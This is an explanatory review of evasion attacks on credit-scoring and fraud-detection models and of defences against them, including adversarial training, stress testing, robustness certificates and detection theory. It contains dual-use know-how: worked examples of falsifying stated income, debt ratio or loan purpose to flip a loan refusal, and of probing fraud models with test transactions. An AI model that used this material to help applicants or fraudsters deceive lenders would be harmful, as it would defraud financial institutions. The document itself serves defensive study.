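# Adversarial training and stress testing as defences against evasion attacks on financial AI models

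## What evasion attacks on financial models are, and what the two defences do

Banks, lenders and payment firms use machine-learning models to decide which loans to grant and which card payments to block. The models learn from past cases with known outcomes, then score each new case. The firm approves or refuses the case by comparing its score with a threshold. Some of the information used to calculate the score comes from the person seeking approval.

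In an invented example, an applicant asks to borrow $12,000 over three years, stating an income of $64,000 and giving "small business" as the purpose. The model puts the risk of default just above the lender's limit. The applicant tries again, stating an income of $71,000 and giving "debt consolidation" as the purpose. The estimated risk falls below the limit and the lender approves the loan, though the applicant is no more likely to repay it. The loan amount and the first income are the medians among about 396,000 loans from Lending Club, a US lending platform. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) used those loans to study this kind of manipulation in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*. Their simulated attacker could alter only the fields that an applicant might plausibly influence: income, the ratio of debt to income, the balance and usage of revolving credit, the loan's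 purpose and the ZIP code.

An *evasion attack* changes an input at the time of decision so that a trained model misjudges it, without changing the model itself. A *poisoning attack* corrupts the data from which the model learns, which makes the model itself faulty. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, places poisoning during training and evasion after deployment. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) think evasion is the more pressing danger for payment fraud, because outsiders rarely have access to the training data and even many fraudsters together could hardly inject enough transactions to shift a model that learns from a payment system's full traffic. That argument weakens where several institutions train a model jointly or retrain it often on fresh data. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey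 of attacks on financial AI, lists poisoning methods for both settings.

Identity theft differs from evasion because a thief who applies in another person's name gives the model accurate data about the wrong person. One crime can involve both. A fraudster with a stolen card number still has to choose an amount and a merchant that the fraud model will let through, and that choice is evasion. Attacks on face recognition are harder to classify. In the second half of 2020, the verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, many by people who wore masks or used deepfakes to claim unemployment benefits. NIST counts these as evasion because the target was a face-recognition model, while Zeng and colleagues put deepfakes against identity checks in a separate category. Under either classification, hardening a credit model does not protect the identity check that comes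 before it.

### Why a financial record differs from an image

Many of the methods for studying evasion attacks come from image recognition, where an attacker adds a faint pattern to the pixels so that a model misclassifies a picture that a person still recognises as a cat. The numerical distance between the original and altered pictures is a fair guide to how noticeable the change is. A loan application is a row in a table, and distance is a poor guide to how much a change to it matters. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives employment status as an example. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one field but makes the applicant a different risk.

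An attacker also cannot change every field. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on financial models, points out that a borrower supplies the income, purpose and term but cannot edit the credit bureau's records. A field that the attacker can influence is called a *mutable feature*. Each field accepts only certain values. A payment must be above zero, and a card must be either a Visa or a Mastercard, but an attack taken unaltered from image recognition can produce a mixture, such as 60% Visa and 40% Mastercard.

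Then there are rules that tie fields together. A loan's monthly instalment follows from its other terms:

instalment = amount × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

where r is the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. For $12,000 over 36 months at 13.33% a year, this gives about $406. An attacker who lowers the amount to $11,000 must bring the instalment down to about $372, or the record contradicts itself and a simple validity check can reject it before it reaches the model. A changed record that still obeys the rules real records obey is a *feasible manipulation*. It need not be a convincing one. A stated income can lie within the normal range and still look odd beside the applicant's job and outgoings, and a human reviewer may notice.

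Fraud models rely on aggregates of past transactions, such as a cardholder's usual spending. Lunghi and colleagues note that these aggregates depend on how the owner has used the account. A thief can therefore choose the amount of a new transaction but can't change the owner's earlier ones.

Researchers who work on images commonly require that an attack leave the true answer unchanged, so an altered picture of a cat must still show a cat. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) drops that requirement for tables. It treats any change as a threat if the change is feasible, affordable and gets the attacker the desired decision, even if it is large and easy to see.

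### What the attacker knows and what a change costs

In a *white-box attack*, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters and training data. If the model is a neural network or a logistic regression, the attacker can compute the gradient, which is how fast the model's error or score changes as each field changes, and then change every mutable field in the direction that helps the attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and pulls the record back inside the permitted limits after each one. Few loan applicants have such access, but testers assume it because it comes closest to the worst case.

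In a *black-box attack*, the attacker works from outside the model, submitting inputs and learning from the answers, which may be scores or just a yes or no. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is easy against an automated online service but unrealistic for one person seeking one loan. Payment fraudsters fall somewhere between. Lunghi and colleagues describe a fraudster who runs test transactions on a batch of compromised cards, loses some of the cards to blocks, and learns from the rest what the model accepts as genuine.

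The attacker can also build a *substitute model*, an imitation of the target trained on the target's outputs or on similar data. The attacker, who has full knowledge of the substitute, works out the manipulation there and then tries it on the real model. This often succeeds because different models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between yes and no.

An *attack budget* limits how far, or at what cost, the attacker may change the input. Niewzwaag and colleagues rescale each continuous field to run from 0 to 1 and let the gradient attacks move it by at most 0.1. If incomes in the data ran from zero to $250,000, an applicant could overstate income by up to $25,000. Zeng and colleagues also set a budget of 0.1 in FraudBench, but they measure numerical fields in standard deviations. For Lending Club incomes, whose standard deviation is about $61,600 in the data of Niewzwaag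 and colleagues, the same 0.1 would allow a change of only about $6,000. Neither budget accounts for the fact that overstating income is riskier when the lender asks for payslips. Zeng and colleagues accordingly describe their budget as a first-order stress test and suggest monetary budgets for future work.

An *adaptive attacker* knows or learns the defence and designs the attack around it. Suppose the lender starts to flag stated incomes that are high for the applicant's ZIP code. An adaptive attacker would change the loan purpose and the debt ratio instead of the income. NIST wants developers to test defences against adaptive attackers because researchers have repeatedly published defences that worked against weak attacks but later failed against stronger ones.

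### The two defences

*Adversarial training* changes the model to produce a *hardened model*. The developer takes past records, alters them as an attacker would, labels them with the correct answer and trains the model on them along with the originals. For example, a borrower who defaulted after stating an income of $64,000 appears again with an income of $71,000 and a different loan purpose, still labelled as a default. The model learns from many such pairs that small changes in these fields should not make a bad application acceptable. Niewzwaag and colleagues use one altered record for every four clean ones. More demanding versions generate new attacks against the current model throughout training.

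Hardening takes more computing time, and according to NIST it usually lowers *clean performance*, the model's performance on inputs that nobody has manipulated. Lunghi and colleagues call it a highly incomplete defence, since training against one type of manipulation typically gives no guarantee against another. They add that a firm that faces no attack may lose accuracy without gaining any benefit.

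An *adversarial stress test* measures how well a model withstands attack, without changing the model. The tester chooses the mutable features, a budget and an attack, applies the attack to records not used in training, and compares the model's performance before and after. The result depends on both the model and the attack, so a good score may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was weak. The two defences work best in alternation. A test finds manipulations that succeed, adversarial training covers them, and another test tries manipulations that the training left out.

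The term "stress test" has a separate meaning in banking. In the Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026), a set of guidelines for banks and their supervisors, it means running a bank or a portfolio through a severe but plausible economic scenario to see what losses would follow and whether capital would cover them. Supervisors also run system-wide exercises. The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) takes 46 banks, insurers, funds and other firms through a hypothetical five-year global recession, in which UK output falls by 4% and the Bank's interest rate reaches 7%. It examines how the firms' reactions combine and does not test whether any individual firm would survive.

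AI has started to appear in these exercises too, which makes the term "stress test" easy to misread. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) describes AI-driven turmoil as one option for the next system-wide exercise. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will add threats from advanced AI to its 2027 test of how firms cope with cyber incidents. Both plans concern the resilience of firms and markets, and neither report mentions feeding manipulated inputs to a credit or fraud model. Here, "stress test" on its own means an adversarial stress test.

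Evasion attacks also differ from recessions because attackers design them around the weak points of a bank's model. The closest equivalent in banking practice is probably the reverse stress test, in which a bank starts from a bad outcome, such as insolvency, and looks for scenarios that could lead to it. Similarly, an attacker starts from the wrong decision they want the model to make and looks for an input that produces it.

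### Measuring performance under attack

*Robust accuracy* is the share of cases that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases that it gets wrong. As Dyrmishi and colleagues point out, the two add up to one only if the attacker starts from cases that the model had classified correctly. The choice of starting cases can change robust accuracy considerably. Suppose a model judges 820 of 1,000 applications correctly and an attack overturns 200 of those. Robust accuracy is 76% among the 820 and 62% among all 1,000.

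Accuracy of any kind is misleading when the cases of interest are rare. A widely used public dataset from Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) contains 284,807 card payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013, of which only 492 (0.17%) were fraudulent. A model that approves every payment is 99.83% accurate and catches no fraud. Likewise, an attack that lets every fraud through barely lowers robust accuracy.

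Looking at frauds and genuine payments separately is more informative. *Recall* is the share of frauds that the model catches, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that are really fraud. A *false positive* is a genuine payment that the model flags. A model that catches 400 of the 492 frauds and flags 1% of the genuine payments would produce about 2,840 false positives, so only one in eight of its alarms would be real.

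These figures change with the firm's threshold, so researchers often use measures that cover all thresholds. *ROC AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen fraud a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine payment. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *PR-AUC*, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over the levels of recall. Guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the share of frauds or defaults in the data, which is 0.0017 for the card data and 0.20 for loan data in which a fifth of borrowers default. A PR-AUC of 0.3 is therefore far above chance for card fraud but not much above it for loans.

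*robROSE* (2020), a paper on fraud detection, favours PR-AUC for very unbalanced data, arguing that ROC AUC can look too optimistic. The card dataset's description on OpenML, a public data repository, makes the same recommendation. But McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show mathematically in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that PR-AUC is not inherently better for comparing models when positive cases are rare. They also show that it can unduly reward improvements for groups in which positive cases are more common, which is awkward for a lender that has to treat groups fairly.

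PR-AUC is also imprecise when there are few frauds, as *Resolving power* (2023) notes, although it gives useful weight to the region where false positives are rare. FraudBench uses a tenth of the card data and tests on a fifth of that, which leaves about ten frauds. Before any attack, its neural network had a PR-AUC of 0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.19 over three runs. An attack would have to lower PR-AUC a lot to be distinguishable from that variation. Comparing results across studies is even harder because they use different metrics. On Lending Club loans, Niewzwaag and colleagues rank models mainly by ROC AUC and Zeng and colleagues by PR-AUC, so their main figures are on different scales.

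## What theory says about adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for a model with a low average error on past cases. Adversarial training looks for a low average error on the worst version of each case that an attacker could produce. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this aim its standard form, the min-max objective:

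minimise over θ the average, over all records (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a record, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and δ a change to the record. S is the set of changes the attack budget permits, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct one. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem. For a loan that ended in default, the attacker looks for the permitted changes to income, debt ratio and purpose that make default look least likely to the model. The minimum outside is the developer's problem of choosing parameters that keep the loss low even under those changes.

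Under this objective, if the loss is low at the worst permitted change, no permitted change will fool the model, however the attacker searches for one. This guarantee holds only if the developer finds the worst change, or something close to it, and the attacker stays inside S, the set of permitted changes.

### One training step

For a neural network, the developer takes a batch of records and attacks each one with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one rule:

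new x = Π( old x + α × sign of the gradient of L with respect to x )

Taking the sign keeps only the direction of the gradient for each field, so every field moves by the same small step α, and Π then brings the record back into S. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 8 brightness levels in total and took seven steps of 2 levels each. On a loan record, Π must also make the change feasible, for example by recomputing the instalment.

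The developer then computes the gradient of the loss again, this time with respect to the parameters, using the altered records with their correct labels, and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For the next batch, the developer generates new attacks against the updated model. With seven attack steps and one update, each batch needs eight gradient calculations instead of the one in ordinary training, which is why adversarial training takes so much computing time.

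The update treats the altered record as fixed, although the worst change may shift when the parameters do. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst point gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. Neural networks are not quite smooth, and PGD finds the worst point only approximately, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues instead tested PGD by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, and from this they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. Their hardened CIFAR10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under their strongest PGD attack. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the figures were 98.8% and 89.3%.

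The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the cheaper ancestor of PGD. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a single step of the full budget ε:

altered x = x + ε × sign of the gradient of L with respect to x

Training on FGSM images cut a digit network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images with a large budget had no robustness against PGD, because a single step produces a narrow range of altered images and the network overfits to them. With a small budget, the loss rises almost in a straight line, so one FGSM step lands close to where PGD would and is a reasonable substitute.

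Goodfellow and colleagues explained the success of their attack, FGSM, by arguing that neural networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts this with measurements showing that the networks were less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. For a linear model, FGSM is exact and can be worked out by hand.

### A linear credit score

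Suppose a lender computes

score = 2 × stated income − 1 × stated debt ratio + 0.5 × length of credit history

with each field rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and approves applicants who score at least 0.8. The credit history comes from a bureau. An applicant with the values 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.6, and the lender refuses the loan.

An attacker who can change each field by up to 0.1 raises the score most by moving every field the full 0.1 in the direction given by the sign of its weight. Raising income by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the score, lowering the debt ratio by 0.1 adds 0.1, and raising the credit history by 0.1 adds 0.05. The total is 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35, which lifts the score to 0.95. No attack within this budget can raise it further, because the largest possible shift in any linear model's score is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights.

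This overstates the danger, because the applicant can't edit the bureau's record. Masking that field, so the attack can't change it, lowers the shift to 0.30. If the lender also checks payslips, the attack can change only the debt ratio.

| Fields the attacker can change | Largest shift | Score after the attack | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.35 | 0.95 | Approved |
| Income and debt ratio | 0.30 | 0.90 | Approved |
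| Debt ratio only | 0.10 | 0.70 | Refused |

For logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, the developer can write the worst case straight into the loss and skip the search. Adapted to mutable features, the formula of Goodfellow and colleagues becomes

loss = log(1 + exp( ε × sum of |w| over the mutable fields − y × (w·x + b) ))

where w·x + b is the score measured from the threshold, and y is 1 for a loan that the borrower repaid and −1 for a default. Ordinary training uses the same loss without the first term. That term makes every record harder to classify in proportion to the weight on mutable fields, while weight on the bureau's fields adds nothing to it. Training therefore moves weight from stated income to the credit history wherever the two carry similar information.

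Developers often discourage large weights with a fixed penalty on their absolute size, known as L1 regularisation. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the adversarial term, by contrast, fades for records that the model already classifies with confidence. If the model fits its data poorly, the adversarial term makes the fit worse.

The formula also assumes that attackers push scores in both directions, whereas loan applicants who manipulate their applications are all trying to get approved. The lender therefore has a cruder defence, which is to raise the approval threshold. If income and debt ratio are mutable, it could raise the threshold from 0.8 to 1.1, and no applicant with a true score below 0.8 could reach it. But the lender would also refuse every honest applicant who scores between 0.8 and 1.1. Adversarial training narrows that band by reducing the weight on mutable fields.

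The example also shows why results on images transfer poorly to loans. If the average weight is 0.1 and the budget is 0.1, an attacker who controls all 784 pixels of a digit can move the score by 7.84, while one who controls six fields of a loan application can move it by 0.06. Small changes add up only when there are many of them, so a dishonest applicant needs to falsify a field with a large weight or change a field by a large amount.

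### Boosted trees

Lenders and payment firms often use gradient-boosted trees instead of neural networks. Such a model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Each tree checks conditions such as whether stated income is below $50,000, then outputs the number stored in the leaf it reaches. The total score therefore changes in jumps. Raising stated income from $48,000 to $49,900 may not change the score, but raising it another $100 may change it a lot. The gradient is zero between jumps and undefined at them, so PGD and FGSM have no useful gradient to follow.

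In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) found the exact smallest successful change by writing the attack as a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which good commercial solvers exist. Each question in the trees becomes a variable that is either 0 or 1. Constraints keep the answers consistent (an income below $50,000 is also below $60,000), select exactly one leaf in each tree and require the leaf values to add up to the wrong decision. The solver then minimises the size of the change. The method can weight each field differently and enforce rules such as "exactly one loan purpose", so it suits financial records better than PGD does.

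The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, but in practice the solver worked on ordinary models. When telling a handwritten 2 from a 6, boosted trees and random forests (averages of many separately trained trees) misclassified at most 0.25% of clean images, yet they were the easiest to fool of the models compared.

Kantchelian and colleagues then hardened the boosted trees by adding newly attacked images at every round of training, about 11 million in total. Each attack could change up to 28 pixels by any amount. The new model was the hardest of those tested to fool by changing a few pixels, and it lost no accuracy on unaltered images. However, small changes spread over many pixels fooled it more easily than they fooled the original model.

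Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, suggested that this approach is weak because boosting never revises its early trees, so trees built before the attacks they needed to resist remain in the final model. They instead changed how each tree splits the data. An ordinary algorithm picks the field and threshold that best separate good cases from bad. Theirs picks the split that separates them best after an attacker has moved any record within the budget of the threshold across it. In their illustration, one split sorts eight of ten points correctly, but all ten lie so close to the threshold that an attacker can make every answer wrong. The robust algorithm chooses another split, which sorts only seven correctly but keeps all seven correct under attack.

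Checking every combination of moves would take too long, so for XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, the training algorithm checks only four cases: nobody moves, everyone near the threshold ends up on the left, they all end up on the right, or they swap sides. The lowest of the four scores is the question's robust score. Each field can have its own budget, and a budget of zero means the field can't change. The trees then rely more on bureau records than on stated income, much as the linear score did.

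On 11 public datasets, none of them about credit or fraud, the average change needed to fool the model grew by a factor of 1.15 to 5.18. Accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0% on a genetics dataset and from 76.0% to 70.9% on a particle-physics dataset, but rose slightly on two small medical datasets. A lender also needs to know how many bad applications a fraudster could alter enough to fool the model, which the average does not measure.

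A developer who doesn't want to change the training algorithm can generate altered records with a black-box attack and retrain on them. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes this for security classifiers, using random search and adding altered copies equal to a quarter of the training set. Retraining helped XGBoost only partly. Under the same type of attack, its accuracy was 32% at a budget of 0.167 and 7% at 0.3, the budget used to make the training copies.

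### Protection stops at the permitted changes

The min-max guarantee covers only the set S. The hardened MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained with a budget of 0.3 per pixel, lost accuracy sharply when attacks slightly exceeded 0.3. In the linear credit score, an applicant who overstates income by 0.3 instead of 0.1 gains 0.6 from that field alone. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) notes that the developer has to fix the budget before training starts. A lender must therefore estimate in advance how much applicants will misstate their data.

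Adversarial training might still protect against changes outside S, and some results seemed to show that it does. The same MNIST network kept good accuracy when Mądry and colleagues limited the overall length of the change instead of the change to each pixel. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, gave another explanation for such results. Digit networks hardened against small changes to every pixel can develop *gradient masking*, in which the gradient no longer leads to a successful attack although one exists. Their network hardened against three kinds of change looked robust to gradient-based attacks but was only 52% accurate once they added attacks that use no gradients.

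*Generalist++* (2025) describes adversarial training as the most reliable defence, but reports that robustness still drops sharply when the test uses a different kind of change from those used in training. Training on more kinds of change may help, but it can lower performance on clean data and improve protection against one kind of change while weakening it against another.

### The price in clean performance

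Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that for some data no model can be both highly accurate and robust. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. There are also d weak features, where d is large, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a small mean η × y. A weak feature is almost useless alone, but with η = 3/√d the sign of their average matches the label more than 99% of the time.

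Now let the attacker move every feature by 2η. The strong feature barely notices, but each weak feature now leans towards the wrong label. The result is the following bound:

if clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most 0.95/0.05 × δ = 19δ

A model with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. A model that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

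To exceed 95% accuracy, a model must follow the weak features in the 5% of cases where the strong one is wrong. But when an attacker flips the weak features of a normal case, the record looks just like one of those exceptions from the opposite class. A model that classifies the exceptions correctly will therefore misclassify the attacked cases, and there are 19 attacked cases for every exception. More data does not help the model tell the two apart.

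Whether this applies to a loan application depends on how many fields an attacker can change and by how much. FraudBench lets an attacker move numerical fields by 0.1 standard deviations. A change that small can flip the weak features only if η is at most 0.05, which under the formula η = 3/√d requires at least 3,600 of them. The Lending Club attacker could change six fields. Six features that weak would together give the right label only about 55% of the time, so a model that ignored them would lose little accuracy.

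In finance, the trade-off arises differently, from fields that the attacker can overwrite completely. Suppose small-business loans default more often than car loans. The stated purpose of a loan then helps the model judge honest applicants, but it's worthless against someone who will write whatever gets the loan approved. A model that withstands that person must ignore the stated purpose and lose the information it carries, however many fields the application has.

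Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when the training set was small, most clearly on MNIST. The altered images acted as extra data. With more real data, the gain shrank, and eventually adversarial training lowered clean accuracy.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the trade-off into a setting that the developer can adjust. They split the error under attack into two parts:

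robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean cases that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. Their method, TRADES, minimises a loss with a term for each:

loss on the clean record + (1/λ) × largest change in the model's output under a permitted attack

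This is a simplified form. In practice, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) sets out, developers measure the change in output as a divergence between two sets of predicted probabilities and use a few gradient steps to search for the largest one. The larger λ is, the more training favours clean accuracy over stability. An example constructed by Zhang and colleagues shows that stability alone is not useful. The correct answer alternates between narrow strips no wider than the attack budget, and the best ordinary classifier has a natural error of 0% and a robust error of 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% on both measures, so it counts as more robust. A lender that tuned λ on robust accuracy alone could end up with a model that hardly distinguishes between applicants.

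The second term of TRADES needs no label, so it can also use records with unknown outcomes. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists extra unlabelled data among the ways to improve both kinds of accuracy together. Lenders have plenty of this data from refused applications. But the usual method also uses an ordinary model to predict the missing labels, and a lender's model has been trained only on applicants the lender accepted. Its predictions are least reliable for refused applicants, who probably include many of the attackers.

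Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) give the most direct reply to Tsipras and colleagues in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. They assume a model flexible enough to draw any boundary, and prove that adversarial training then moves the boundary away from the ideal one by at most a constant times ε if the ideal boundary is smooth, and a constant times √ε if it has corners. They attribute the loss of accuracy to models that are too simple, as Preetum Nakkiran did earlier. Experiments support part of this. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD ended up giving every image the same label, and Chen and colleagues had to use deeper trees on some datasets to keep accuracy up.

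The two theorems are compatible. Morris and colleagues show that, for well-behaved data, the loss of accuracy vanishes as the attack budget shrinks. Tsipras and colleagues chose data for which the budget is large enough to reverse most of the evidence. Their strong feature also takes only two values, whereas the theorem by Morris and colleagues requires data that vary continuously. Financial records don't meet that requirement either, because they include categories such as loan purpose and card type.

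The new theorem also requires a great deal of data. For d fields, the number of records must be of the order of (1/ε) to the power C × d, with C between 1.5 and 3. Ignoring constants, six fields and a budget ε of 0.1 require between a billion and a billion billion records, whereas the Lending Club study had about 396,000 loans. So flexible models may reduce the clean accuracy lost in exchange for robustness, but the theorem does not assure a lender that its own loss will be small. In contrast, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, also from 2026, proves that for one family of models and data, a fixed loss of clean accuracy remains even with unlimited data, except in a special case.

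*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026), a position paper, attributes the trade-off to shortcuts, meaning correlations that hold in the training data but break when conditions change. Its remedy is to rely on features that cause the outcome. This needs care in credit, because a borrower's actual income affects whether they can repay, but the model sees stated income, which can be false. The remedy would favour verifying income over removing it from the model's inputs.

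### Conflicts between kinds of change

An attacker can make a small change to every field or a large change to one, and Tramèr and Boneh proved that protection against one of these attacks can rule out protection against the other. They used nearly the same data as Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and many weak ones. A model that relies on the strong feature withstands small changes everywhere but fails when the attacker reverses that feature. A model that adds up the weak features withstands a large change to any one of them but fails when the attacker changes them all slightly. On this data, every model's error averaged over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than giving every case the same answer.

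The effect was milder on real data. On MNIST and CIFAR10, hardening a model against several kinds of change usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with hardening against each alone. The exception was the MNIST network with masked gradients. Tramèr and Boneh also considered an attacker who mixes two kinds of change in one input, using a portion of the total allowed change for each. For some pairs, such as pixel noise and rotation, the mixture was more effective than either attack alone, so a model that passes a separate test for each kind of change can still fail when an attacker combines the two.

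The conflict arises only when the attacker can reverse the strong feature, which is often not possible in finance. An applicant can neither nudge nor reverse a bureau record, so a model that relies on one as its strongest feature is safe from both attacks. If the strongest evidence is a document the applicant can forge, such as an uploaded payslip, the lender can either rely on it and risk forgery or rely on many small statements and risk a little exaggeration in each.

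Researchers are gradually reducing the problem. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, train a network with several specialised parts and route each image to the part that suits it. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, this raised accuracy by 2.37 percentage points over the best earlier method against an attacker who picks the most damaging of three kinds of change. They also warn that an attacker may steer an image towards the wrong part. Both kinds of evidence concern images, and a gain of about two points suggests that the conflict remains.

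### What a certificate guarantees

A failed attack does not prove that a model is safe. A *robustness certificate* is a proof that no permitted change to a given record alters the model's decision. For a linear model, calculating one takes a single subtraction. In the credit example, when income and debt ratio are mutable, the largest possible shift in the score is 0.30, so the lender can certify the refusal of anyone who scores below 0.50. The applicant who scores 0.6 gets no certificate, which is correct because the attack on that application succeeds.

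Other models need a bound on the worst case. For boosted trees, a simple bound adds up the highest leaf value that the applicant can reach in each tree within the budget. If the sum is below the threshold, no permitted change can win approval. The bound can be too pessimistic. Suppose one tree adds 0.5 for an income above $70,000 and subtracts 0.2 otherwise, while another adds 0.5 for an income below $60,000 and subtracts 0.2 otherwise. The bound is 1.0, but no single income gets 0.5 from both trees, so the true maximum is 0.3. With a threshold of 0.8, the certificate fails although the record is safe. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes certificates in general as rigorous but often conservative.

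The exact method of Kantchelian and colleagues avoids the pessimism but is slow. If the solver proves that the smallest successful change exceeds the budget, the proof serves as a certificate of robustness. On their hardened trees, however, the solver had not finished after a day. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* similarly reports that methods that quickly trained good robust trees tended to produce trees that were slow to verify, and vice versa. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) adds that certified methods often scale poorly to tables with many fields and mixed rules, which limits their use in finance.

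*CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) handles such rules faster, but for a different purpose. It certifies *recourse*, which means proving that a refused applicant has an affordable change that would win approval. It works on any ensemble of trees, allows immutable fields and costs that add up across fields, and takes milliseconds per person. It can miss a change that exists, but it never certifies one that does not work. In simulated deployments, it could guarantee recourse to 70% of refused people in 11 of 12 settings.

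Recourse and evasion are mathematically the same, because both change a model's inputs to turn a refusal into an approval. The model cannot distinguish an applicant who earns more from one who falsely reports the same higher income. A lender that guarantees most refused applicants an achievable path to approval therefore guarantees it to dishonest applicants too, unless the path requires changes to fields that the lender verifies.

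Even a perfect robustness certificate guarantees only that the model's decision on a particular record will stay the same under the permitted changes. It doesn't show that the decision is correct, so a model that refused everyone would receive a certificate for every applicant. Tramèr and Boneh note that certified defences, like ordinary ones, typically cover one kind of change. If 90% of test records receive certificates, the same share of new applicants will do so only if they resemble the test records, and people trying to defeat the model may not.

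## What theory says about detecting manipulated inputs

Adversarial training is meant to help a model make the right decision on a manipulated record. A firm can also try to detect the manipulation, then refuse the record, hold it or pass it to a human reviewer. Researchers often merge these two aims, although a model can achieve one without the other. Suppose a borrower who would default earns $64,000 but states $71,000. A hardened model that refuses the loan has classified the application correctly without detecting the false income. If a detector flags the income, the lender still has to decide whether to make the loan, because some people who exaggerate their income would repay.

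Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that being able to decline to answer helps a detector less than one might expect.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr calls a detector robust on a record, up to a distance ε, if it classifies the original record correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. One can use any such detector to build a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2.

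Suppose a detector is robust to changes of up to $10,000 in stated income, and it rejects the record of an applicant who earns $64,000 but states $69,000. A classifier built from this detector searches the incomes within $5,000 of the stated one, from $64,000 to $74,000, for a version of the record that the detector accepts, and gives the detector's answer for that version. The search always succeeds because the range includes the true income, which the detector accepts. The answer is always right because every income in the range is within $10,000 of the true one, where the detector either rejects the record or answers correctly. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

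The construction also works in reverse, turning a robust classifier into a detector. If the classifier is robust up to ε/2, the detector can reject any record that has a neighbour within ε/2 that the classifier labels differently. This detector is robust up to ε, but it also rejects unmanipulated records near the decision boundary, so its clean accuracy can fall as low as the classifier's robust accuracy.

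The search is trivial with one field, but with many fields and a neural network it becomes an optimisation problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, so no firm would run such a classifier. The theorem is still useful for checking published claims, because the construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and the evidence so far suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computing power. A strong claim about a detector at distance ε should therefore be as surprising as the same claim about a classifier at ε/2.

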